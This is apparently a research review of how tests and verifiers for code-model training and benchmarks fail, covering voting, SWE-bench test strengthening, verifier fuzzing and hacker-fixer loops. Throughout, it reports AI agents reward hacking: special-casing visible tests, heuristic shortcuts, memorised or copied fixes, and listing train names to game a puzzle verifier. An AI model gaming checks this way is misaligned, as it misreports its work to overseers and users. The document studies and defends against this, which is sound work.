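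Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, measured what extra reference programs add. Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, wrote tests for 114 problems from TestCase-Eval, each with three accepted Python programs. The study compared three sources for a test's expected output: the model's own answer, the output of one accepted program, and the output that all three programs agreed on.

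The models were poor at writing expected outputs. When the three programs agreed on the output for an input, the first model's expected output matched it 27.8% of the time and the second model's 50.1%. Every test was confirmed in only 2.5% of the first model's suites and 5.1% of the second's, even though each suite had at most three tests.

Running a single reference solution determines a test's expected output but doesn't establish that its input is valid. To show the effect, Liang and colleagues compared ordinary suites with suites chosen from a pool that also contained six mutated inputs. They scored each suite by the share of wrong programs it caught, first with one reference solution and then after removing every test on which another accepted program failed or gave a different output. They repeated the comparison on 142 problems they had used while developing the method.

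| Problems | Model | Gain from mutation, one reference | Gain after the full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 development | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.6 points | 0.0 points |
| 142 development | Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 points | −1.5 points |
| 114 TestCase-Eval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 114 TestCase-Eval | Qwen3.5-9B | 12.6 points | 2.2 points |

Most of the apparent gain from mutation was false because many mutated inputs broke the rules of the problem. Programs handled these inputs differently, and each difference counted as a caught bug. After the full check, asking the model for more tests beat mutation by 6.0 to 18.8 points with the same number of candidate inputs. An increase in TNR is therefore weak evidence of better tests unless someone has also checked that the inputs are legal.

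An input on which accepted programs disagree is usually invalid, but not always. Two doctoral students in software engineering independently judged 300 of these disputed inputs without knowing how any program had behaved on them. In the weighted results, both students called 94.4% of the inputs invalid and 3.6% valid. A lab that drops every disputed input would therefore lose few good tests. Those few may be unusually valuable, though. Each input in these problems has one right output, so a valid input on which accepted programs disagree exposes a bug in at least one of them.

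The study also tested whether it helps to tell a model which wrong programs its inputs have caught. Some runs received the real results, and others received scrambled results with the same number of catches. On the TestCase-Eval problems, real feedback was 0.1 points better than scrambled feedback for one model and 0.5 points worse for the other. On 138 further problems, it was 2.0 and 0.3 points better, but the larger lead disappeared once the researchers equalised the number of usable inputs. These results are weak evidence about systems such as the one by Shi and colleagues, where a much stronger model reads and runs the wrong program, because the models in this study saw only the programs' identifiers and not their code.

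### Problems without a trusted solution

Newly written problems have no accepted solutions to run, so the expected outputs are usually chosen by vote. A model writes several programs, the pipeline runs them all on each input, and the most common output becomes the expected one. The vote can choose a wrong output if many of the programs make the same mistake.

Suppose the toy problem asks for the largest sum instead of the positions, so that each input has one right output. For the list 7, 7, 1, that output is 14. If each program independently has a 20% chance of getting this input wrong, at least five out of nine programs will print 14 about 98% of the time.

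Suppose the model tends to misread "two different elements" as "two elements with different values". A program based on this misreading adds 7 and 1 and prints 8. If 70% of the programs the model writes contain the misreading and the rest are correct, at least five of the nine print 8 about 90% of the time.

| Programs voting | Independent errors: majority is right | Shared misreading: majority is wrong |
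|---|---|---|
| 9 | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| 17 | 99.7% | 96.0% |

Adding votes makes the majority answer more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. The size of the majority doesn't show which case applies, because seven votes out of nine can occur in either. The misreading changes the answer only when the largest value appears more than once, so most of the voted outputs would still be right, but the wrong ones would be on the edge cases that the extra tests are meant to cover.

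Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coder*, rely on voting to train their X-Coder models, for which other models write all the tasks, solutions and tests. After the vote, their pipeline weights each test from 1 to 4 by the size of its input, then splits the tests at random into two halves. It selects the program with the highest weighted score on the first half and keeps the task only if that program also has the highest unweighted score on the second.

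The held-out half protects against a program that wins by luck on a few heavily weighted tests, but not against a shared misreading of the problem, because the same vote produced the expected outputs for both halves.

To measure how often the vote is right, Wu and colleagues applied it to 500 existing problems with verified tests, keeping 20 tests for each. With programs from DeepSeek-R1, the voted output was correct for 94.4% of tests with four programs, 94.7% with eight and 95.1% with sixteen. Quadrupling the number of programs therefore reduced the error rate only from 5.6% to 4.9%. The rate would have fallen much faster if the programs made errors independently, so most of the remaining errors are probably shared between programs. On problems from the contest site CodeChef, accuracy stayed at 92.8% however many programs voted.

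Mixing models helps somewhat. In a separate experiment, four DeepSeek-R1 programs reached 89.9%, two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from a Qwen3 model reached 92.6%, and four from each model reached 92.9%. Four DeepSeek-R1 programs reached 94.4% in the other experiment, so results can be safely compared only within the same experiment.

An accuracy of 94.7% per test may still leave many suites with a wrong output. If the errors were spread evenly, only about a third of 20-test suites would be free of them. The errors probably cluster in a minority of problems, because the program that the pipeline selected passed all 20 verified tests on 85% of problems. Wu and colleagues also reduce the effect of these errors by basing the reward on the fraction of tests passed, so one wrong output doesn't cancel the whole reward.

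A manual review of 150 synthetic tasks found that the voted outputs were correct for 87.3%. Of the wrong outputs, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying any printed output, which led to tests with empty expected outputs. Wu and colleagues then added a filter for this. They also discarded the 36.9% of tasks on which GPT-5 passed none of the voted tests, reasoning that such tasks are probably ambiguous. Discarding these tasks may also remove some tests with a shared error, but only if GPT-5 doesn't make the same mistake.

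Zhou and colleagues use a different cross-check for problems that a model has invented. The model writes an efficient solution and a slow one that tries every possibility. The slow program is easier to get right and, because it works differently, is less likely to contain the same bug. The system keeps a problem only if the two programs agree on every test that the slow one can finish. This raised the share of problems with a correct efficient solution from 86% to 94%, but it discarded 27% of the problems. By those figures, roughly 17 of every 27 discarded problems had a correct efficient solution. The comparison also can't check the largest inputs, on which the slow program runs out of time.

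Using model-written code to correct tests can also replace a correct expected output with a wrong one if the code has a bug. The method of Huang and colleagues has this risk. A model first proposes expected outputs and criticises them from four points of view, such as edge cases and the wording of the specification. It then writes its own implementation and runs the tests on it. When a test fails, the model revises the expected output until the test passes or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

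The step seems to help on balance. With GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, 57.7% of the expected outputs were right, compared with 46.3% for an earlier method that used discussion alone. But Huang and colleagues found that all of a problem's expected outputs were right for only 16.8% of problems. If these suites were used as an all-or-nothing reward, correct programs would get no reward on about five problems out of six.

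## Stronger tests for repository bug fixes

A repository task gives a coding agent an existing software project and asks it to make a change, usually to fix a bug. The best-known collection is SWE-bench, which draws on public GitHub projects. Each task has an issue (a written description of the problem), the project's code before the fix, and the gold patch (the code changes that the developers accepted as the fix). The tests also come from the developers. Some fail on the old code and must pass after the change, while others already pass and must keep passing (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened.

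Methods for contest problems rely on precise problem statements and many accepted solutions, which repository tasks lack. Issues are informal and may describe one failing case without specifying the correct behavior in others, and the gold patch is usually the only accepted fix. Repository tests also call functions inside the project, so they can depend on names and error messages that are not in the issue.

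A small task from the web framework Django shows how much passing patches can differ. The issue asks Django to handle memoryviews, Python objects that give access to raw bytes, when it builds a web response. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model attack the official tests, and three of its patches passed. The table's last column adds an invented test with the byte 255, which is never valid in UTF-8 text.

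| Patch | What it does with a memoryview | Official tests | Test with byte 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | Converts it with bytes() | Pass | Pass |
| Same behaviour, different code | Converts it with tobytes() | Pass | Pass |
| Plausible but wrong | Decodes the bytes as UTF-8 text and encodes them again | Pass | Fail |
| Special-cased | Always returns the word "memoryview" | Pass | Fail |

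The byte 255 is a good extra test input because both wrong patches fail on it and both correct ones pass. A test that required the patch to call bytes() would also reject the wrong patches, but it would reject a patch that calls tobytes() too, even though the result is the same.

### Covering the changed code and attacking the tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5 to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks in two stages. In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes new tests that include corner cases. It then looks for tests that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and rewrites them to check only whether the issue is resolved. The system keeps the tests that the gold patch passes. Next, it traces which lines in the same function or class affect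 the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

A test can run a line without checking its result, so in the second stage the model alters the gold patch to create mutants that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the gold patch. If a mutant judged faulty passes all the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it. If a mutant judged equivalent fails, the tests are probably too strict, and the model loosens them. In the Django example, a mutant that used tobytes() would guard against a test that required bytes().

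Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents on its leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now fails, of 500 | Average fall in score |
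|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, initial tests only | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests against mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

UTBoost is an earlier system that also has a language model write additional tests. It predates GPT-5, so part of the difference may come from the stronger model. Most of SWE-ABS's effect came from the initial tests. Covering more lines added little, but the mutants exposed gaps in another 53 tasks. The process cost about $5 per task on which it caught a patch. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with several programming languages, scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

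The number of rejected patches that were wrong is less certain. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks whose tests still enforced details of the gold patch, despite automatic steps meant to prevent this. They corrected or removed those tests before computing the final figures. Without these 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, so almost a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose tests needed manual repair.

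Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false negative rate of 10.6%. However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The second share is what matters for a reward, and it remains unknown. Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and classified each by error type, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35). This supports the rejections, but the published categories include none for valid patches.

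Even Yu and colleagues' leading example is debatable. To resolve a Django issue, a patch must pass the database password through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The gold patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail a new test that uses an integer password. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention integer passwords. Whether the 25 patches are wrong therefore depends on whether a developer should have known that Django had to support integer passwords.

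### When a patch that passes is wrong

Yu and colleagues looked for wrong patches among agents' ordinary attempts, while Rajan had a model deliberately look for them and measured how many tasks accepted one. The model received the issue, the tests that its patch had to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which it was told not to copy. It proposed up to three patches for each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Django or the astronomy library Astropy.

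A patch that passes the tests may be a correct fix, so passing doesn't show that an attack has worked. Rajan first compared the text of each passing patch with the gold patch. Another model then wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which ones the issue described. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input.

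| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The hackable share depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. A model in training doesn't normally see the gold patch, so the last row is closest to its situation. The sample has only 49 tasks, 11 of them hackable, so the 95% interval for the 22.4% is about 13% to 36%. Other projects may have better or worse tests.

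Comparing each patch with the gold patch changed the results substantially. Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 tasks, but on three of them every passing patch was identical to the gold patch or only trivially different. Counting those three tasks would have given a rate of 28.6%, the figure in the first version of Rajan's paper. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it. The model may have remembered the published fix, or the fix may have been so short that it was the obvious way to pass.

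A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch can still be correct. One Django issue reports that a function ignores an empty list of fields. One of the attacker's patches handles only an empty list, while the gold patch handles any empty collection, but both fix the reported problem. After reading Sonnet 4's patches, Rajan judged that a real hack had passed in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). An earlier study, PatchDiff, also ran agents' patches alongside the gold patch. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchDiff's reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as wrong, and could not settle most of the others.

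Counting only differences on inputs described in the issue is safer, but it can miss real faults. Someone who writes an issue about one feature rarely mentions that the rest of the program should keep working, yet a patch that breaks something else is wrong.

Rajan also checked whether agents pass hackable tasks more often. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, had hacked than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass by any means. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with tasks on which the attacker had passed the tests, a single run showed no clear difference, though three runs combined gave some evidence of one.

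### Running every new test twice

Once someone has found a wrong patch, a model can write a test to reject it. The test works if it passes on the gold patch, a check that Rajan calls the gate, and fails on the wrong patch. The byte-255 test from the Django example does both.

Many model-written tests fail the gate. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests to repair 11 tasks. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six failing tests from an earlier run and found a specific mistake in each. One asserted that a Django function decodes special characters in web pages, but the function encodes them.

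Asking another model whether a test works cannot replace running the test. Across four versions of the experiment, a model judged 92 times that a test would block a particular wrong patch. Running the tests gave a conclusive result in 61 of these cases.

| Result of running the test | Cases |
|---|---|
| Passes on the gold patch and fails on the wrong patch | 31 |
| Passes on both patches | 16 |
| Fails on the gold patch | 14 |

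The judge was therefore right about half the time. In the version without the gate, it classified 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The first version of the paper relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

With the gate, the confirmed number was two, but this isn't a fair measure of what the gate adds because a software error gave the test writer the wrong targets in that run. Of the 20 patches it worked against, 19 differed from the ones Rajan had verified.

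A test can pass the gate and still reject correct patches other than the gold patch. The test that required bytes() would meet both conditions, since it would pass on the gold patch and fail on both wrong patches, but it would also reject a correct patch that used tobytes().

### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan then applied the same checks to training data from SWE-smith, a project that creates repository tasks by inserting bugs into working code. The project had released 5,016 records of an agent's work, which had been used to fine-tune a coding model. Each record was included because its patch had passed the tests, so the tests acted much like a reward.

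Rajan compared 873 agent patches, one per task, with the gold fixes. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the gold fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described. A language model then reviewed the 19.4% and judged 60 patches to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. One loaded only 400 of the 589 required components, and another dropped two security checks from a login service. The model judged most of the other differences harmless, and in 15 of the harmless cases the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold fix did.

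A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 that the first had judged wrong and judged another 32 to be wrong. Both models judged 6.4% of the cases wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. No person labelled any of the cases. In a similar set from another project, R2E-Gym, the first model judged 5.4% to be wrong.

After a second pass over the SWE-smith data, Rajan had 324 wrong fixes and produced a test for 290 of them that passed on the gold fix and failed on the wrong one. This was much better than the result of the earlier repair experiment, probably because the comparison had already found an input on which the two patches differed, and the test writer could start from that input. Among 384 rewarded patches from Open-SWE-Traces, a dataset by Nvidia, Rajan found 9 wrong fixes (2.3%) and produced such a test for each. In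 two of those 9 tasks, the original tests checked only unrelated changes from the same update, so a patch that ignored the issue would have passed.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) counted faulty tasks instead of faulty patches. It started with 17,861 training tasks whose tests failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch, which is the usual check. An agent with access to the gold patch and the tests then wrote other patches and ran the tests on them to see whether the tests matched the issue.

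| Finding | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tests accept a plausible wrong patch | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| The tests are too strict or check something else | 4,028 | 22.6% |
| The gold patch doesn't fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| The issue leaves out something the tests require | 1,233 | 6.9% |

The 30.0% is compatible with Rajan's 6.9% because a task counts toward the 30.0% if its tests accept even one wrong patch, however rarely an agent would write it. The exact shares are uncertain because a model judged which patches were wrong, but tests that were too strict or checked the wrong behavior were almost as common as tests that were too weak.

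*Arctic-SWE* strengthened the test suites for the 5,351 tasks with weak tests. Each new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, and the gold patch still had to pass. This worked for 4,909 suites, nearly all of which were then used in a training experiment. For the 1,233 tasks with incomplete issues, *Arctic-SWE* left the tests unchanged and rewrote each issue to state what the tests required.

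### Examining each passing run

Anyone writing tests in advance has to predict where agents will go wrong. TestJack, built by Yao and colleagues, instead examines each patch after it has passed. An agent running GPT-5.5 splits the task description into separate requirements and compares them with the patch and the existing tests. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must pass on the gold patch and fail on the patch under review. A second agent then checks, without relying on the gold patch, that the description requires the tested behaviour. If the second agent accepts at least one test, TestJack counts the run as refuted.

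For example, one task from the music server Navidrome requires a new database column that stores the locations of album images. Only one official test changed, and it checks whether the program finds an image file in a folder. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code that finds the files but never created the column, so the program couldn't store their locations. TestJack's test caught the missing column by setting up a temporary database and checking for it.

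Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 passing runs from five benchmarks, and TestJack refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). The three largest benchmarks supplied all but 83 of the runs.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |

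DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refuted runs, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. Its creators wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from real projects. The detailed task descriptions may partly explain the high rate, because they give an agent more requirements to miss than a short bug report does.

Rajan found a much lower rate for DeepSWE. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on a later version of the benchmark and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. However, 542 of the patches (about 40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the description. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review reduced the number to 12. The two studies used different runs and benchmark versions, but much of the gap probably comes from their standards for counting a difference as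 a fault. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound, and the true rate could be well above that but well below 43.5%.

Unclear descriptions are one reason such judgements differ. For example, one DeepSWE task asks for a flag that shows whether a text window is following the newest entries, but doesn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off. The reference sets it to false. All 30 passing runs that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true, which also fits the description. TestJack counts a missed requirement as a flaw in the description, not the run, if the requirement is unstated and more than half of the models miss it. This rule is imperfect because most models can also miss a clear requirement.

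Examining every run would be expensive during training, which can involve many thousands of runs. The costs that Yao and colleagues report for three of the benchmarks average about $9 per run. They also tried a cheaper method that examines up to three runs per task and applies the resulting tests to all the others. It found 72.4% of the runs that the full method had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But the full method had refuted only about half of the 1,863 runs that the cheaper method rejected.

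A reward suite resembles this cheaper method because it applies the same tests to every patch without further review. SWE-ABS's tests for the same three benchmarks rejected 248 runs, and again the full method had refuted about half of them. The full method isn't a perfect standard, but such low agreement makes it risky to treat every rejection by a shared test as proof that the patch is wrong.

### Tests that reject correct work

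OpenAI examined the opposite fault, tests that reject correct solutions, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026). It audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed and found such tests in at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The news site The Decoder misreported 59.4% as a share of all the tasks. Such tests are most likely to turn up in tasks that models often fail, so the rate among the other tasks is probably much lower.

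According to The Decoder's report, some of these tests enforce a particular way of writing the fix, and others check functions that the task never describes. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. If a test requires a detail that the issue doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while a model that works out its own correct fix gets no reward.

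OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after reviewing model attempts and failures and estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, based on a separate audit of the full set, classifies 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, some because their tests require the same class names as the original code.

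Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the best-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder also mentions that some copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

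SWE-ABS and TestJack can't correct for overly strict original tests, because both examine only patches that have already passed. Their corrections can lower an agent's score but never raise it. TestJack reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on SWE-bench Pro from 51.4% to 36.4%, but any correct patch that the original tests had rejected still counted as a failure.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a way to find tests that are too strict. Language models first flagged 108 tasks whose tests seemed to demand more than the issue did. Another model then loosened the suspicious requirement without seeing any agent's patch. At least one of the loosened tests still had to fail on the old code, while the gold patch and every patch that had previously resolved the task had to pass them all. The researchers then ran the loosened tests on patches that had failed the original ones. If some now passed,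 the requirement may have been unfair. But looser tests also accept more wrong patches, so the researchers needed control tasks for comparison.

Fairer tests can still be easy to fool. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks for a second version. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the new version, once from the agent's normal view and once with access to the tests. It hacked 23. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but only looked up the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan produced a test that the reference solution passes and the hack fails. On another 35 tasks, the tests accepted patches that comparison with the reference solution couldn't classify as right or wrong.

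## Special-cased programs and what more tests cannot catch

A single new test rejected the Django patch that always returned the word "memoryview", and most special-cased programs are just as easy to catch. A program for the toy problem that stores the answers to the visible tests must still print something when given an unfamiliar list. If it prints "1 2" by default and the list holds ten random numbers, it will be right about once in 45 tries, because there are 45 possible pairs. It would be right on two such lists about once in 2,000 tries.

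Fresh inputs work here because the fallback answer is nearly always wrong. In a yes-or-no problem, though, it may be right most of the time. Suppose a program always prints "NO" and a generator draws each test input independently.

| Share of inputs whose answer is "NO" | Chance that the program passes 20 tests | Tests needed to cut the chance to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 20 |
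| 80% | 1.2% | 62 |
| 95% | 36% | 270 |
| 99% | 82% | 1,375 |

Each entry in the middle column is the share raised to the power of 20. For example, 0.5²⁰ is about one in a million and 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. This is the probability that a randomly drawn suite contains only inputs for which the constant answer is correct. Among 1,000 problems with 95% "NO" inputs, about 360 would have suites that reward the constant answer every time a model tries it.

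Drawing more inputs of the same kind is a slow way to catch the program, while a single input built to have the rare answer catches it immediately. He and colleagues write generators for each category of answer, which produce such inputs.

A program that mixes real work with guessing is harder to catch. If 12 of the 20 inputs are small enough to solve by exhaustive search, the program only has to guess the other eight. It passes a balanced suite once in 256 tries and the 95% suite two times out of three.

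### What held-out tests caught in EvilGenie

The EvilGenie benchmark measures how well unseen tests work when agents can special-case. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection and gave each agent a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a test script and most of the test cases. They held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each had ten minutes per problem.

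Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the suite rejected some valid outputs or contained tests that broke the problem's rules. A program that follows the problem statement may be unable to pass such a suite. The agents special-cased answers in 9 of their 27 attempts at these problems, but in only 4 of their 435 attempts at the others. The table below shows how the special-cased programs fared, with counts converted from the published percentages. The last row shows programs with a heuristic shortcut, such as searching only some of the possible solutions.

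| Programs | Failed visible tests | Passed visible tests, failed held-out tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased, unambiguous problems | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Special-cased, ambiguous problems | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Heuristic shortcut, unambiguous problems | 25 | 3 | 3 |

The held-out tests exposed seven of the ten special-cased programs that passed the visible tests. The three they missed were all for ambiguous problems. A program could solve such a problem properly and hard-code only the answer to a faulty test, and it would then pass most unseen tests too.

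The three heuristic programs in the bottom right corner, all by Claude Code, are more worrying for a reward because they didn't need to know any test input. Gabor and colleagues blame the LiveCodeBench problem's poor distribution of test cases. The held-out tests were a random part of the same suite, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. Hiding tests protects against memorised answers, but only a different kind of input can expose a shortcut that works on every kind already in the suite.

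Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to judge each program from its code and the problem statement. Among 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which they counted as reward hacking, GPT-5 missed two and wrongly flagged three. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes. The held-out tests flagged 14 programs from the three agents, but only seven were special-cased. Of the others, three used heuristics, three were legitimate but too slow, and one failed to handle an edge case.

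The judges were better at finding cheats. The held-out tests also flagged seven other programs, which is useful for a reward because those programs were wrong too.

The judges may also be less accurate than their results suggest. People reviewed only 27 programs, nearly all of which some automatic method had flagged, so any cheating that every method missed counts as honest work. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges did substantially worse on repository tasks than on contest problems in an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench.

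### Restating the problem

Another way to expose a memorised answer is to change the problem in a way that shouldn't matter. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests this on logic puzzles instead of code. Each puzzle describes several trains, labels each one eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A verifier that only checks whether the answer labels the given trains correctly will also accept a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

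The isomorphic test renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works on the renamed puzzle, while a list of train names fails because the names no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original puzzle but fails the renamed one.

Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano gave 368 such answers, GPT-5 gave 4 and Olmo 3.1, an open 32-billion-parameter model, gave 13. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 83 at the highest. Eight models not known to have had RLVR training gave none. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but RLVR doesn't always produce it, since two Olmo 3 models also trained with it gave none. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

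Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the isomorphic verifier. In the run with the original verifier, the two verifiers' scores moved together until about step 250, but by the end the original verifier's score was about 3.5 points higher, out of a maximum of 10. In the run with the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per verifier and used one kind of puzzle, so it shows that a model can learn a shortcut from a weak verifier, but not how often this happens with code.

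The idea also works for code, and nobody needs to know the right answer to use it. In the toy problem, adding 1,000 to every element doesn't change the best pair of positions. On the list −5, −2, −9, the program that starts both maxima at zero finds no positions, but on 995, 998, 991 it correctly prints "1 2". The two results should match, so the difference reveals the bug. However, a program that always prints "NO" would pass this kind of test because its answer never changes, so balanced categories of answers are still necessary.

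### Flaws outside the test inputs

All these methods rely on each new test having some chance of rejecting a wrong program. If a wrong program passes each independent test with probability q, it passes all N tests with probability q^N, so adding tests helps only if q is below 1.

A faulty checker can accept a wrong program on every possible test. Suppose the checker for the toy problem accepts any pair whose sum is at least as large as the reference's, and never checks that the two positions differ. A program that prints the position of the largest element twice then passes on every possible list, so the only solution is to fix the checker. An environment that lets a program influence its own grading also has to be repaired, since adding tests won't fix it.

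Fuzzing can reveal some of these flaws before training starts. Verifier fuzzing feeds wrong or malformed answers to the verifier and looks for any that it accepts, much as ordinary fuzzing feeds strange inputs to a program. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built pairs of verifiers for arithmetic, structured tool calls and short Python functions. Each pair had one strict verifier and one with deliberate but realistic bugs. An answer that the buggy verifier accepts and the strict one rejects points to a flaw worth repairing.

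The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Since Ray put the bugs there, these figures don't measure how common such bugs are in practice. In a stepwise version of the code experiment, the buggy verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the correct value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. More tests alone would not have caught the 29 programs that the verifier's rules let through.

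Ray also tried existing open-source verifiers. One for mathematics, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's stricter rules counted as wrong. A stricter alternative accepted none of them, but it could read only 76% of all answers, while math-verify could read 90%. A third tool, for tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A verifier can therefore have a low false positive rate just because it can't read many answers.

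### Attacking and repairing the verifier

Ray's fuzzer looks for kinds of mistakes specified in advance. A hacker–fixer loop uses a language model to look for them instead. One model, the hacker, tries to earn the reward without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the verifier to reject what the hacker found, and a third does the task to check that the repaired verifier still accepts a proper solution. The cycle then repeats with the repaired verifier.

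*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) first measured the problem on 1,968 command-line tasks for agents. Three leading models, told to cheat but not shown the verifiers, managed to cheat on 323 tasks (16%). A follow-up paper that reports the same number of cheating runs puts the figure at 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), so the share depends partly on how researchers count tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

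Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, where programs must compute correct results faster than a reference, the success rate fell from 62% to 0% for attacks based on published weaknesses and from 76% to 0% for attacks without such hints. These figures come from a single KernelBench task, but all the KernelBench tasks share a verifier. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a more varied benchmark, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% with hints and from 39% to 17% without them.

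The repairs also made the verifiers reject some honest solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the final verifier initially accepted no honest solutions from the two models tested, because the researchers had checked each repair against only one reference solution. Relaxing two of the defences brought acceptance back to 98% for one model and 92% for the other, without increasing successful attacks. A repository test that passes on the gold patch can likewise reject other correct patches.

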